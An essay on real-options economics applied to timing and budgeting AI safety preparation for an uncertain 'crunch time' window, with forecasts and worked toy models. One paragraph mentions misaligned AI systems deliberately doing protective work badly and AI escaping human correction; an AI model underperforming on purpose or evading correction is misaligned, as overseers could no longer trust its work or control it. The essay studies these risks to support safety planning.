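# Real-options reasoning for AI safety preparation when the length of the window is uncertain

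## The decision: preparing for a period whose start and length are unknown

AI safety preparation is the research, spending, institution-building and lawmaking done now to keep future AI systems under human control. Many people who do this work expect AI systems to eventually take over most AI research. Progress would then speed up, perhaps greatly, until the systems became too powerful for anyone to correct. The window is the period between those two points. If protective work matters most during the window, the years before it are a time to prepare.

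Nobody knows when the window will open or how long it will stay open. Foundations, companies and governments must still decide how much to build in advance, how much money, staff and authority to keep in reserve for later use, and when to stop waiting for better information. Economists study such decisions with real-options theory, which they use to calculate the value of being able to act later. Planners who cannot agree on probabilities use robust decision-making to find plans that would work acceptably across many possible futures.

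### Why the window may count for more than the years before it

Ajeya Cotra set out the case for the window, which she calls crunch time, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025. Cotra led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024 and has since joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

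If it becomes clear that AI does nearly all the research at the leading AI company, ten to thirty years of expected progress might happen in a year or two, or even six months. At first the systems might not be very dangerous, yet they would already supply an enormous amount of skilled labour. Cotra wants society to move as much of that labour as possible from making better AI to protective work, including alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), patching software flaws before attackers find them, defending against engineered diseases and building tools for negotiation. Systems that excel at AI research could also train other systems for fields where AI is still weak. A foundation that now spends over 80% of its grant money on salaries might then spend most of it on computing time.

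The forum post *Slowing AI* adds reasons that have more to do with people. Near the end, researchers would have a clearer idea of what the critical systems look like and could choose their problems accordingly. Companies could pay the extra cost of making an actual system safe, whereas today they can only guess at its design. Governments would be trying to act. The post concludes that time in the window is broadly more valuable than time before it, though by an unclear amount, and that many of the reasons hold only if the people involved realise they are in the window.

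Cotra's plan also works only if the window lasts at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown and people can see it coming. If AI went from useful to overwhelming within days or weeks, only protection already in place would help. The plan could also fail if systems became brilliant at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, or if misaligned systems did protective work badly on purpose. Cotra guesses that the most likely failure is companies doing too little safety work because their competitors are close behind. For example, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might put only 100 of them on safety. Wiblin notes that no company has committed to a figure for safety work.

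Each of these failures makes work finished beforehand more valuable, so saving everything for the window is also a gamble. A foundation has to split its endowment between grants now and AI labour later. A laboratory has to decide what share of its computing power to give to safety, and who may reallocate it at short notice. A government has to decide which legal powers to create before it knows whether it will use them.

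### What one can prepare, and how long it takes

The lead time of a piece of work is the time between starting it and being protected by it. Cotra advises using the years before the window to do what the AI systems of that time will be worst placed to do, which for her is mostly work with a long lead time that extra intelligence cannot shorten much. Her first example is physical infrastructure, including stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines and the wider equipment of biodefence. Her second is social consensus. An idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI progress and direct much of AI's computing power to solving the problems it creates takes years to become familiar enough for officials to consider it. AI systems could help find the terms, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, talk and ratify the treaty. Theoretical work is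 also hard to shorten when a solution takes three or four insights that each build on the one before, because even a hundred AI systems working in parallel must go through them in order.

Most of that list is *fixed preparation*, meaning work that someone pays for before the window opens and cannot later use for anything else. A statute about one class of AI system is fixed, and so is a monitoring technique that works only on current designs. Some preparation is only partly fixed. A stockpile of masks does nothing against the theft of an AI model, but it would help in an ordinary pandemic, so its buyer loses less by being wrong about AI.

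*Flexible capacity* consists of resources that can be put to a use chosen later, such as money, computing power, generalist staff and unused legal powers. Cotra and Wiblin discussed whether Open Philanthropy's best move might be to have billions of dollars ready and spend them very fast on AI labour when the window opens. Money alone may not be enough, since the leading company might keep its best systems to itself or charge more than a foundation can pay. To hedge against the price, Cotra suggests owning GPUs, the chips that run AI, renting them out in ordinary times and redirecting them when the window opens. Shares in chip makers would also be a partial hedge, because they should gain value as computing power gets more expensive. The owner of the chips would still need a deal to run the newest models on them.

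*Readiness spending* is early spending that makes flexible capacity faster or more productive to use. Cotra said that a grant at Open Philanthropy usually starts with a fairly junior employee and then goes through two or three layers of approval, sometimes four. A billion-dollar purchase of AI labour would need a different process, and she did not know what it would look like. Readiness spending includes designing that process in advance, repeatedly testing which parts of a grantee's work AI can already do, and removing rules that make AI harder to adopt in government than in industry. A laboratory can do something similar by increasing, in steps, the share of AI labour that goes to safety, so that the last increase is smaller.

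### Two ways of being wrong

The window date is when the window opens, and the window length is how long it stays open. Errors about them waste effort differently.

Suppose a foundation expects the window to open in 2028 and spends its whole endowment by then on tests that fit the AI systems of 2027. If the window opens in 2034 instead, and AI systems by then work on other principles, the tests will no longer apply and the foundation will have no money for new ones. Its error about the date would do the same damage even if it had predicted the window's length exactly.

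Suppose a laboratory knows exactly when the window will open. It plans to start building a secure computing facility that day, allows eighteen months for the work, and expects the window to last at least two years. The window lasts only twelve months, so the facility is ready six months after the window closes.

A little algebra separates the two cases. Let the window open at time T and last for D. Let a piece of work start at time s with lead time L, so that its protection arrives at s + L. The part of the window that it covers is

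T + D − max(T, s + L),

or zero if that comes out negative. For work that starts at the opening, s equals T and the expression shrinks to D − L. The date has dropped out, and everything depends on the length. For work that starts today, s is zero, and the work covers the entire window whenever L is shorter than T. Here the date does most of the deciding, and the length matters to coverage only if the work is late. Anyone who means to wait therefore needs an estimate of the length, and there are far fewer of those.

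Cotra has spoken of "a 12-month window or two-year window or six-year window" before events run out of control. The table below applies D − L to those three lengths. Its last column gives the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by probability. Cotra gave no probabilities, so each length is given a weight of one third purely for the arithmetic.

| Lead time of work that starts at the opening | Protection in a 12-month window | In a 24-month window | In a 72-month window | Expected protection |
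|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 21 months | 69 months | 33 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 15 months | 63 months | 27 months |
| 18 months | none | 6 months | 54 months | 20 months |
| 36 months | none | none | 36 months | 12 months |

The average length here is 36 months. A planner who used only that average would dismiss the 36-month project as useless, though it has a one-in-three chance of giving three years of protection. They would also expect 18 months of protection from the 18-month project and overlook the one-in-three chance of getting none.

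Expected value can also be misleading. In the 18-month row, nine tenths of the total comes from the six-year window. If a month of protection is worth more in a short, frantic window than in a long one, averaging the months makes the plan to start late look better than it is.

### When the window might open

Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, usually called timelines, are evidence about when the window will start. They are rarely about the window itself, so it matters which level each forecaster has in mind.

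The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is the published milestone closest to the start of the window.

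Their forecasts have shifted quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a lesser milestone covering only software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still put only a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher before 2029. The forecasters were swayed most by a METR estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters warn that they published in haste.

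Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is two to three years away. In December 2025 his estimate was five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), which also reports that he has admitted to using urgent language partly to get the attention of governments and the public. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that by AGI he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

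The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gives a much later date. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports the panel's median forecast for AGI as 2050. The panel counts AI as AGI only if it beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. AI could take over AI research well before it met that standard, so a median of 2050 does not rule out an early window. The survey also closed in May, months before METR's estimate.

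There is evidence against relying on either end of the range. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last eighteen months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, the superforecasters' most of all. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. That counts against relying on 2050. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI completes in real work are far shorter than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. To some extent, the two camps are looking at different companies. Naam's critique uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has released less detail, whereas the November forecast relies most heavily on an estimate of Anthropic's pace.

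To use any such forecast in a calculation, a planner can turn it into an opening rate, h: the chance per year that the window opens, given that it has not opened yet. With a constant h, the chance that the window is still closed after t years is e^(−ht). Suppose someone sees a 1 in 5 chance that it opens within five years. Then

1 − e^(−5h) = 0.2, which gives h = −ln(0.8) / 5 ≈ 0.045 per year.

Dividing 0.2 by 5 gives 0.04, which is slightly too low because in later years the rate applies only to cases in which the window is still closed. At a rate of 0.045, the chance that the window has opened reaches one half after about fifteen and a half years.

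By the same conversion, a forecast of "more likely than not by the end of 2027", counted from 10 November 2026, implies an h of at least 0.61, while a median of 2050, counted from the date of the LEAP survey, implies about 0.029. The first rate is about twenty times the second, partly because the forecasts concern different milestones. A constant rate is also a simplification, since h should rise or fall with the evidence. Some writers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, prefer to plan on a broad distribution of dates.

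### How long it might last

Estimates of length are scarcer and rest more on judgement. Cotra treats about twelve months as the default, and Wiblin summarises her view as perhaps a year or less. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, well under a year later. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that gives around a year to superintelligence if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone. They also estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens and the superhuman researcher also arrives in 2027, less than a year will separate the two.

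The widest spread, from under six months to more than ten years, appears in the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project. In it, Brendan Halstead adjusts the group's model of the time between the automated coder and AI that dominates top experts. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production, and that effect would make periods of more than five years quite unlikely. He therefore caps each simulated run at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. He also gives each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown research steps that must happen one after another. The interval he models only roughly matches the window, because it starts when AI has taken over coding, possibly before it has taken over most research, and ends with AI that outperforms every expert but may still be open to correction.

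All of these figures are for a transition that nobody deliberately slows. Cotra would like the transition to take at least ten times as long as she expects by default. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The length therefore depends partly on policy, and a planner who treats it as beyond human control will misjudge the value of being able to change it.

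The window's start date and length may also be connected, since some expect a later window to open more slowly. Even if a later window were the same length, the world might be better placed to handle it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that governments would have had more time to adopt AI tools, which could improve their decisions.

### Whether there will be a single window

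People on AI safety forums used the phrase "crunch time" for years before Cotra's interview, and an objection to it is nearly as old. The phrase assumes that the decisions affecting how advanced AI turns out are clustered in one period, which may not be true. The most important decisions may already have been made, or they may come in several clusters years apart, or thin out gradually as people lose influence over events. The critical period may also differ by role, for example between legislators and engineers.

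*Hinges and crises* illustrates this objection with several possible trajectories. In one, everything speeds up continuously and geopolitics changes a great deal, so that a critical period comes and goes before anyone builds a superintelligence. In another, narrow AI systems visibly advance technologies such as fusion, and regulation follows. In a third, systems built for persuasion destabilise politics first. Anyone holding reserves for one decisive moment would deploy them late in all three.

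Cotra partly accepts this objection. She does not regard crunch time as wholly special, thinks nobody should wait for it before acting, and imagines many small pauses and redirections along the way. The objection is strongest against plans that release all their resources on a single signal. It is weaker against spending on readiness, because an organisation that can move money quickly can do so more than once.

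A single window might also open without general agreement that it has. In 2026, the host of a second podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, said in *It's Crunch Time* that crunch time "is arguably here now", while LEAP's median for AGI that year was 2050. Wiblin described to Cotra how a foundation might see the early signs, spend $10 billion, and have nothing left when the signs turn out to mean little. Fear of that outcome could make a foundation hesitate through much of a twelve-month window. Cotra doubts that benchmark scores will settle such arguments, since AI systems keep reaching the top of each test without posing a threat to the world. She would watch how many of a company's code changes AI has both written and reviewed, and whether its researchers are making discoveries faster. She considers faster discovery very clear evidence, but evidence that would arrive very late.

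## How the value of keeping an option open is calculated

Suppose a foundation can pay 4 units, say $4 million, for a monitoring technique that works on one design of AI system. If the systems of the window turn out to have that design, the technique will be worth 10. If they have another design, it will be worth nothing, and the foundation cannot get its money back. It gives each outcome a probability of one half. The expected net value of starting now is

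½ × 10 − 4 = 1.

If the foundation waits a year and by then knows which design has won, it will pay only when the technique is useful. Waiting is then worth

½ × (10 − 4) = 3.

The extra 2 comes entirely from the half of cases in which the foundation would have wasted its 4.

However, the window could open during that year, with probability q. Suppose a programme begun today would be ready in time, but one begun after the window opens would achieve nothing. Starting now is still worth 1, while waiting is worth 3(1 − q), so waiting is better only if q is below two thirds.

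The chance q concerns the window's date. The assumption that a late start achieves nothing depends on the window's length, since it holds only if the window is shorter than the programme's lead time.

At the AI Futures Project's opening rate of at least 0.61, q is at least 46% and waiting is worth at most 1.6. At the LEAP panel's rate of about 0.029, q is near 3% and waiting is worth 2.9. Starting now is better only when the rate is above 1.1.

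### Three conditions

Waiting has this extra value only if the spending is irreversible, the uncertainty will shrink during the wait, and the decision-maker can delay.

If the foundation could recover its whole 4 whenever the technique proved useless, starting now would be worth 3, the same as waiting would be worth if there were no risk of the window opening. If it could recover half, starting now would be worth 2. Fixed preparation is like spending on equipment that has only one use, such as fishing fleets, an example the OECD mentions in discussing cost-benefit analysis.

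The evidence must also reduce the uncertainty enough to change the decision. Suppose a year's evidence will point to the right design only 80% of the time. The technique then has a net value of 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 after favourable evidence and −2 after unfavourable evidence, in which case the foundation would not start. Favourable evidence arrives half the time, so waiting is worth 2 instead of 3, and the foundation should start now if q exceeds one half. If the evidence is only 60% reliable, the technique still breaks even after unfavourable evidence, so the evidence cannot improve the decision and any chance of the window opening favours starting now.

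At an opening rate of 0.61, waiting for the 80% evidence is worth 1.09, barely more than starting now. So under an early forecast, the case for delay depends heavily on how much we would learn in a year.

Ordinary events can make it impossible to delay. For example, the only team able to build the technique may be about to take another job. The foundation must then act now or never, so it should act now and take the 1.

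### Quasi-option value and real-option value

Economists first used this reasoning to decide whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that a planner who expects to learn more about the value of such land should give extra weight to preserving it, even if the planner is not risk-averse. Claude Henry published a similar argument that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

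The link to finance came later. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, final version 1986), McDonald and Siegel gave the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can delay the canal and still build it later, but it cannot restore the ecology after building it. They analysed this choice as a financial option. Just as the owner of a share option has the right to buy the share at a fixed price, the government has the right to pay the construction cost and receive the canal's benefits. Stewart Myers had named such rights real options in 1977, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the subject to a wide audience with their 1994 book.

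The environmental and financial traditions ended up with different measures of option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the definitions:

- *Quasi-option value* is the value of waiting and learning, minus the value of waiting without learning anything.
- *Real-option value* is the most one can expect when free to start now or later, minus the most one can expect when the choice is now or never.

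If the foundation waited but learned nothing, it would carry out today's plan a year late, which is worth 1 − q. The quasi-option value of waiting is therefore 3(1 − q) − (1 − q), or 2(1 − q). The real-option value is 3(1 − q) − 1, or zero if that is negative.

| Chance that the window opens first | Value of waiting and learning | Quasi-option value | Real-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
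| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Wait |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | Wait |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | Equal |
| 9/10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | Start now |

In the last row, the quasi-option value is still positive because news would help anyone who had waited, but waiting is a mistake. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify delay, whereas a positive real-option value is. To decide with quasi-option value, Traeger adds it to the value of starting late without learning anything, then compares the total with the value of starting now.

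The two measures can also differ when there is no risk of losing the opportunity. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) uses an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth 600. Waiting, and building only if the price rises, is worth 773, so the real-option value is 173. Committing today to build next year whatever the price is worth 545, so the quasi-option value is 227. An investor should pay at most 173 for permission to delay, because the quasi-option value leaves out the cost of building a year late.

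Economists took some time to agree that the measures differ. In the version of *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) published in 2000, Fisher concluded that they were equivalent. In 2005 Mensink and Requate found a faulty inequality in his argument, and he conceded the point.

### How far benefits must exceed costs

The foundation had one chance to delay and two possible outcomes. In McDonald and Siegel's model, an investor can start a project at any time, while its value, V, keeps changing. The cost, I, is fixed, and the opportunity never expires. V grows at an average rate of r − δ, where r is the interest rate and δ is what the investor gives up each year by not having the project, as a fraction of V. V also moves randomly, and its volatility, σ, is the typical size of that movement in a year, as a percentage.

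The best policy is to start when V first reaches some threshold, V\*. The gain at that moment is V\* − I, but it lies in the future, so the investor has to discount it. On average the discount factor is (V/V\*)^β, where β is the solution above 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

Today the opportunity is therefore worth (V\* − I) × (V/V\*)^β. Raising the threshold increases the gain but lengthens the wait. The best compromise is where the derivative with respect to V\* is zero, which gives V\* = β(V\* − I), or

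V\* = I × β/(β − 1).

If r = δ = 0.04 and σ = 0.2, the middle term of the equation for β disappears, leaving 0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.04. Hence β = 2 and V\* = 2I, so the project must be worth twice its cost before the investor should start. Starting also gives up the right to wait, which is worth I at the threshold, so the full cost of starting is 2I.

The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to go ahead whenever benefits exceed costs. The size of the error in this rule depends mostly on volatility. Both r and δ stay at 0.04 throughout the table.

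| Volatility σ | β | Threshold V\*/I | Value of the opportunity when V = I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.37 | 1.42 | 0.13 × I |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 × I |
| 0.3 | 1.57 | 2.76 | 0.36 × I |
| 0.4 | 1.37 | 3.73 | 0.45 × I |

If delay costs more, the threshold falls. With σ at 0.2, doubling δ to 0.08 reduces it from 2 to 1.39.

An investor who follows the rule may never start. If a project is worth exactly its cost today and its value has no trend, that value has only an even chance of ever doubling. A firm can accept never starting because it loses only a possible profit, but a society that never builds a protection may suffer the harm it was meant to prevent.

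The formula also gives an absurd answer for much AI safety work. Delaying a factory by a year loses a year's sales, but delaying a technique that protects nobody until the window opens loses nothing, provided it is ready in time. Its δ is therefore zero, so β falls to 1 and the threshold becomes infinite. McDonald and Siegel note that an investor in this position never starts. This calculation omits the chance that the window opens before the technique is ready. They show that a risk of suddenly losing the opportunity lowers the threshold as a higher interest rate would. That risk corresponds to uncertainty about when the window opens, but their model has no equivalent for how long it lasts.

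### The bad news principle

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) concludes that an investor should commit now if the loss from delay is greater than the chance that news will reveal a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake. The foundation has a one-half chance of making a mistake that would lose it 4, so avoiding the mistake is worth 2. Delay has an expected loss of 3q, because the foundation loses the 3 if the window opens first. It should start now if 3q is greater than 2, which means q is greater than two thirds, the same threshold as before.

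The comparison does not depend on how good the good news might be. This is the bad news principle. In the foundation's example, when q is zero, waiting remains worth 2 more than starting now as the value of a success rises. If a success is worth 20 instead of 10, starting now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 8. If a success is worth 100, the figures are 46 and 48.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why the profits that follow good news don't affect when to invest. Someone who invests today and someone who waits for good news will both collect all of those profits, so the two choices differ only in what happens before the good news arrives. A price ceiling that affects only very profitable years would therefore reduce the value of a project without changing when a firm should start it.

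The value of success no longer cancels out if the window may open first, because a foundation that waits could then lose the success. When a success is worth 20, the foundation should start now if q exceeds one quarter. When it is worth 100, a q of just over 4% is enough. The enormous value of success is therefore an argument for early safety work only if delay could forfeit that success.

Bernanke also uses an urn of white and black marbles to show how an investor's beliefs become more stable as evidence accumulates. Each piece of good news adds a white marble, and each piece of bad news adds a black one. One more white marble raises the white share from 50% to 60% if the urn holds two of each color, but only to about 51% if it holds twenty of each. Investors with little evidence therefore learn the most from the next piece of news, which gives them a reason to wait for it. But uncertainty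 affects the decision only if it will shrink soon.

*Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders* provides some evidence that people behave this way. In its experiment, students and traders made choices broadly in line with the theory.

### When waiting does the lasting damage

In the examples so far, only the spending was irreversible. Kolstad pointed out in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) that climate policy has a second irreversibility, since the damage from emissions can also be permanent. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less now to avoid that damage, but it may equally want to spend less on pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* (2000) also deals with both irreversibilities.

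The foundation's decision changes in the same way if waiting can do harm. Suppose that whenever the technique would be useful, a year without it causes a harm of H that nobody can undo, such as the theft of a model. Leave out the chance that the window opens. Starting now wastes 4 in half of cases, and waiting causes H in the other half, so the foundation should start if H is greater than 4. For a technique with a probability p of being useful, it should start if

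p × H > (1 − p) × 4.

When p is one tenth, H must exceed 36. Both mistakes are irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot decide between those who would delay AI bills because laws are hard to repeal and those who fear harm during the delay.

Larry Epstein showed more generally in 1980 that expecting to learn more is not always a reason to keep more in reserve. Suppose a planner sets aside a reserve x now and acts again when news arrives. Let π be the probabilities the planner will then assign to the possible states of the world, and let J(x, π) be the best expected result from that point on. Better information makes π vary more from one piece of news to another, without changing its average.

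Epstein's condition concerns ∂J/∂x, the benefit of a slightly larger reserve. If this benefit is a convex function of π (one that curves upwards), more variation in π raises its average, and a planner who expects better information should hold a larger reserve. If it is concave, the planner should hold a smaller one. If it is neither, the condition does not determine whether the reserve should be larger or smaller.

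Learning the price of AI labour earlier can raise or lower the amount a foundation should spend in the first year. Suppose a foundation has 100 to spend over three years, and the harm in each year equals 1 divided by that year's spending. Depending on the price of AI labour, money saved from the second year to the third will buy either four times as much or four ninths as much, with equal probability. If the foundation will learn the price only in the third year, it should spend 32.1 in the first. If it will learn the price before the second year, it should spend 32.7, because it can divide its reserve better between the last two years and so needs a smaller one. Suppose instead that the benefit of each year's spending equals its square root. The same early information then lowers the best first-year spending from 26.5 to 25.3, leaving a larger reserve.

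The direction depends on how much harm a year with almost no spending does. In the first version, such a year is disastrous, so the foundation has little freedom to shift money between years. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise reports that the case for flexibility fails when spending in one year is a poor substitute for spending in another. The paper also concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, and whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) had already warned that some results for all-or-nothing choices need changing when a planner can choose any amount.

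### What has no market price

For a firm, V is the market value of a claim on a project's future income. A government cannot sell a claim on the benefits of a canal, so McDonald and Siegel take its V to be the analysts' best guess at the gain in welfare. Safety work is closer to the canal, because nobody trades a claim that pays out when a monitoring technique prevents a disaster or an unused legal power turns out to be needed. A planner can still observe much of the cost, since chips, computing time and salaries have prices.

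AI safety preparation has no market price whose movements could be used to measure the volatility, σ. This is a serious gap because raising σ from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the threshold for acting from 1.42 to 3.73 times the cost. People can assume a high volatility to support waiting or a low one to support acting, and there is no data to settle the dispute. Planners also have to choose the discount rate themselves. For risk-averse investors, McDonald and Siegel derive it from the returns on assets with the same risk as the project, but no such assets exist for AI safety.

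The formula also assumes that V moves smoothly and that the investor knows its current value. News about AI often comes in jumps, as Kokotajlo's April revision did. Planners do not know the current V of a safety technique, and may still not know it after the window has closed.

The two-step calculation needs none of these market figures. It uses the planner's own probabilities and values, so its answer is only as good as those estimates. The planner can also run the calculation backwards to see how precise the estimates have to be. With a 46% chance that the window opens within the year, the foundation should start now if a success is worth more than about 13 and wait if it is worth less, so it only needs to estimate that value well enough to tell whether it is above or below 13.

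## Choosing the mix of fixed preparation and flexible capacity

The foundation in the previous section had to decide whether to fund one technique. Most organisations preparing for the window can spend part of their budget on fixed preparation now and keep the rest flexible. The right split depends mainly on the window's length, because a short window may close before flexible capacity has achieved much.

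### What flexibility costs

Economists first studied this trade-off in factories. George Stigler argued in 1939 that firms facing large swings in demand will want adaptable plants, but that adaptability adds to costs. *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries* (Weiss, 2001) quotes his comparison of two plants. One is certain to make X units a week, and the other is designed to be "passably efficient" anywhere from half of X to twice X. If output is X, the specialised plant will make it more cheaply.

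In Weiss's formula, making q units costs f + cq², where f is a fixed cost and c determines how quickly the cost of each extra unit rises. The inflexible plant has no fixed cost but a high c, while the owner of the flexible plant pays f to get a lower c.

Suppose producing output q costs cq², where c is 1 in the inflexible plant and ½ in the flexible one, and flexibility costs an extra f. If output is always 10, the inflexible plant costs 100 and the flexible plant costs 50 + f, so the owner should pay at most 50 for flexibility. If output is 5 half the time and 15 the other half, its average is still 10, but the average of q² rises from 100 to 125, so flexibility is worth up to 62.5. At a price of 60, the owner should buy flexibility only if output varies this way.

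Manufacturers seem to choose in roughly this way. *The Endogeneity of Employment Adjustment Costs* (Fleischman, 1996) compares how much employment varies in American manufacturing industries with how much it costs them to change the number of production workers. In all twelve sectors, industries with more volatile employment tended to have lower adjustment costs, and the relationship was statistically significant in eight. The relationship was particularly strong in food processing, where firms must work when the harvest comes in and cannot easily stockpile goods to even out production. Weiss also finds that food manufacturers are more flexible than other firms, and suggests that the cost of storing perishable goods may explain this.

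Protective work can be perishable too, like the tests in the first section that fitted only the AI systems of 2027. But the comparison with factories is limited, because Fleischman found some evidence that firms' choices have more to do with predictable seasonal swings than with random ones. A cannery can learn from each year's harvest whether its arrangements work, whereas nobody preparing for the window has been through one before.

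Flexibility is also worth more to people who expect to learn more before they act. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, formalised this idea and used it to explain why people hold liquid assets, such as cash, or delay irreversible investments. If an organisation will learn nothing before it spends its reserve, being able to choose how to spend it has no value. Similarly, the foundation in the earlier example had no reason to wait for evidence that was only 60% reliable.

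Another measure of inflexibility is the share of costs that is sunk, or irreversible. In *Exports and Production Technology under Volatile Exchange Rates*, Bell models a firm that waits for a favourable exchange rate before building a factory to serve a foreign market. Without uncertainty, the firm builds once the rate reaches 0.5. At a volatility of 0.4, it waits until the rate reaches 1.39 if a tenth of its costs are sunk, and 2.75 if nine tenths are. If the firm can also choose its technology, it picks a less specialised one when volatility is higher.

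Bell notes that the flexible factory may still cost more upfront, as long as less of that cost is sunk. Similarly, the chips that Cotra suggests owning are expensive, but the owner can rent them out or sell them.

### Buying capacity before the need is clear

Researchers who study production planning usually treat this as a two-stage problem. The firm buys capacity before it knows what demand will be, then makes the best use of that capacity once demand is known. A planner finds the best purchase by working backwards. For each possible purchase, the planner works out the best use in every possible future, averages the results and subtracts the cost.

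Fine and Freund (1990) analysed factories that can switch between products in this way. *Investments in Renewable and Conventional Energy* does the same for a power company that can invest in renewables, inflexible plants such as nuclear and coal, and flexible gas plants, when both demand and renewable supply vary.

Flexible capacity lets people who are idle in one place help in another when needs arise at different times. It can also be worthwhile when needs arise together, which matters because several things might go wrong at once during the window. *Investment Strategies for Flexible Resources* (Van Mieghem, 1998) shows that a flexible resource can be worth its extra cost even if demand for two products always rises and falls together, provided the products differ enough in what they earn or cost.

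Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation protects AI models from theft, which is worth 10 per unit of work, and patches public software, which is worth 6. A quiet year brings 50 units of each kind of work and a busy year brings 100, and the two are equally likely. Specialists cost 4 per unit of capacity and generalists cost 4.8.

With specialists alone, the organisation does best to buy 100 units for security and 50 for patching, which gives an expected net value of 450. It could instead buy 50 units of security specialists and 50 of generalists, who would patch software in quiet years and move to security in busy ones, for an expected net value of 460. The organisation then does no patching in busy years, but it spends much less on staff who would often be idle.

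Staff may be flexible in only one direction. *Analysis of the Benefits of Resource Flexibility, Considering Different Flexibility Structures* gives the example of a service company whose senior technicians can also do junior technicians' work. A safety team has similar flexibility if its senior researchers can run routine tests when necessary.

### Dividing a budget of 100

The model below applies this reasoning to the window's length. It is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

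An organisation has a budget of 100 units. It spends x on fixed preparation and keeps 100 − x as flexible capacity. The window will last either 6 months or 24 months, with equal probability. Each unit of fixed preparation yields 1 unit of protective work in either window. Each unit of flexible capacity yields 0.4 in the 6-month window and 2 in the 24-month one. Total protective work is therefore

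- 40 + 0.6x in the short window
- 200 − x in the long window.

The model omits the date because it assumes that the fixed work is ready before the window opens. The flexible yields are consistent with a lead time of six weeks. Capacity that takes six weeks to redirect and then works at a steady rate is active for 4.5 months of the short window and 22.5 months of the long one, five times as long.

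Suppose the organisation wants the most protective work on average, and let p be the probability of the short window. Moving one unit from flexible to fixed gains 0.6 in the short window and loses 1 in the long window. The move is worthwhile only if

0.6p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.625.

At even odds, the organisation should keep everything flexible, because that gives it 120 units of work on average, compared with 100 if it spends everything on fixed preparation.

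That calculation treats the 200th unit of work as being just as valuable as the 40th. In reality, an organisation would deal with the most urgent problems first, so later units would probably add less. One simple way to represent diminishing returns is to let the benefit equal the square root of total work. The organisation then maximises

½√(40 + 0.6x) + ½√(200 − x).

At the best x, the derivative is zero, so 0.6/√(40 + 0.6x) = 1/√(200 − x). Squaring both sides gives 0.36(200 − x) = 40 + 0.6x, so x = 33⅓. The organisation should spend one third of its budget on fixed preparation.

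| Plan | Work in a 6-month window | Work in a 24-month window | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 100 | 100 | 10.00 |
| All flexible | 40 | 200 | 10.23 |
| One third fixed | 60 | 166.7 | 10.33 |

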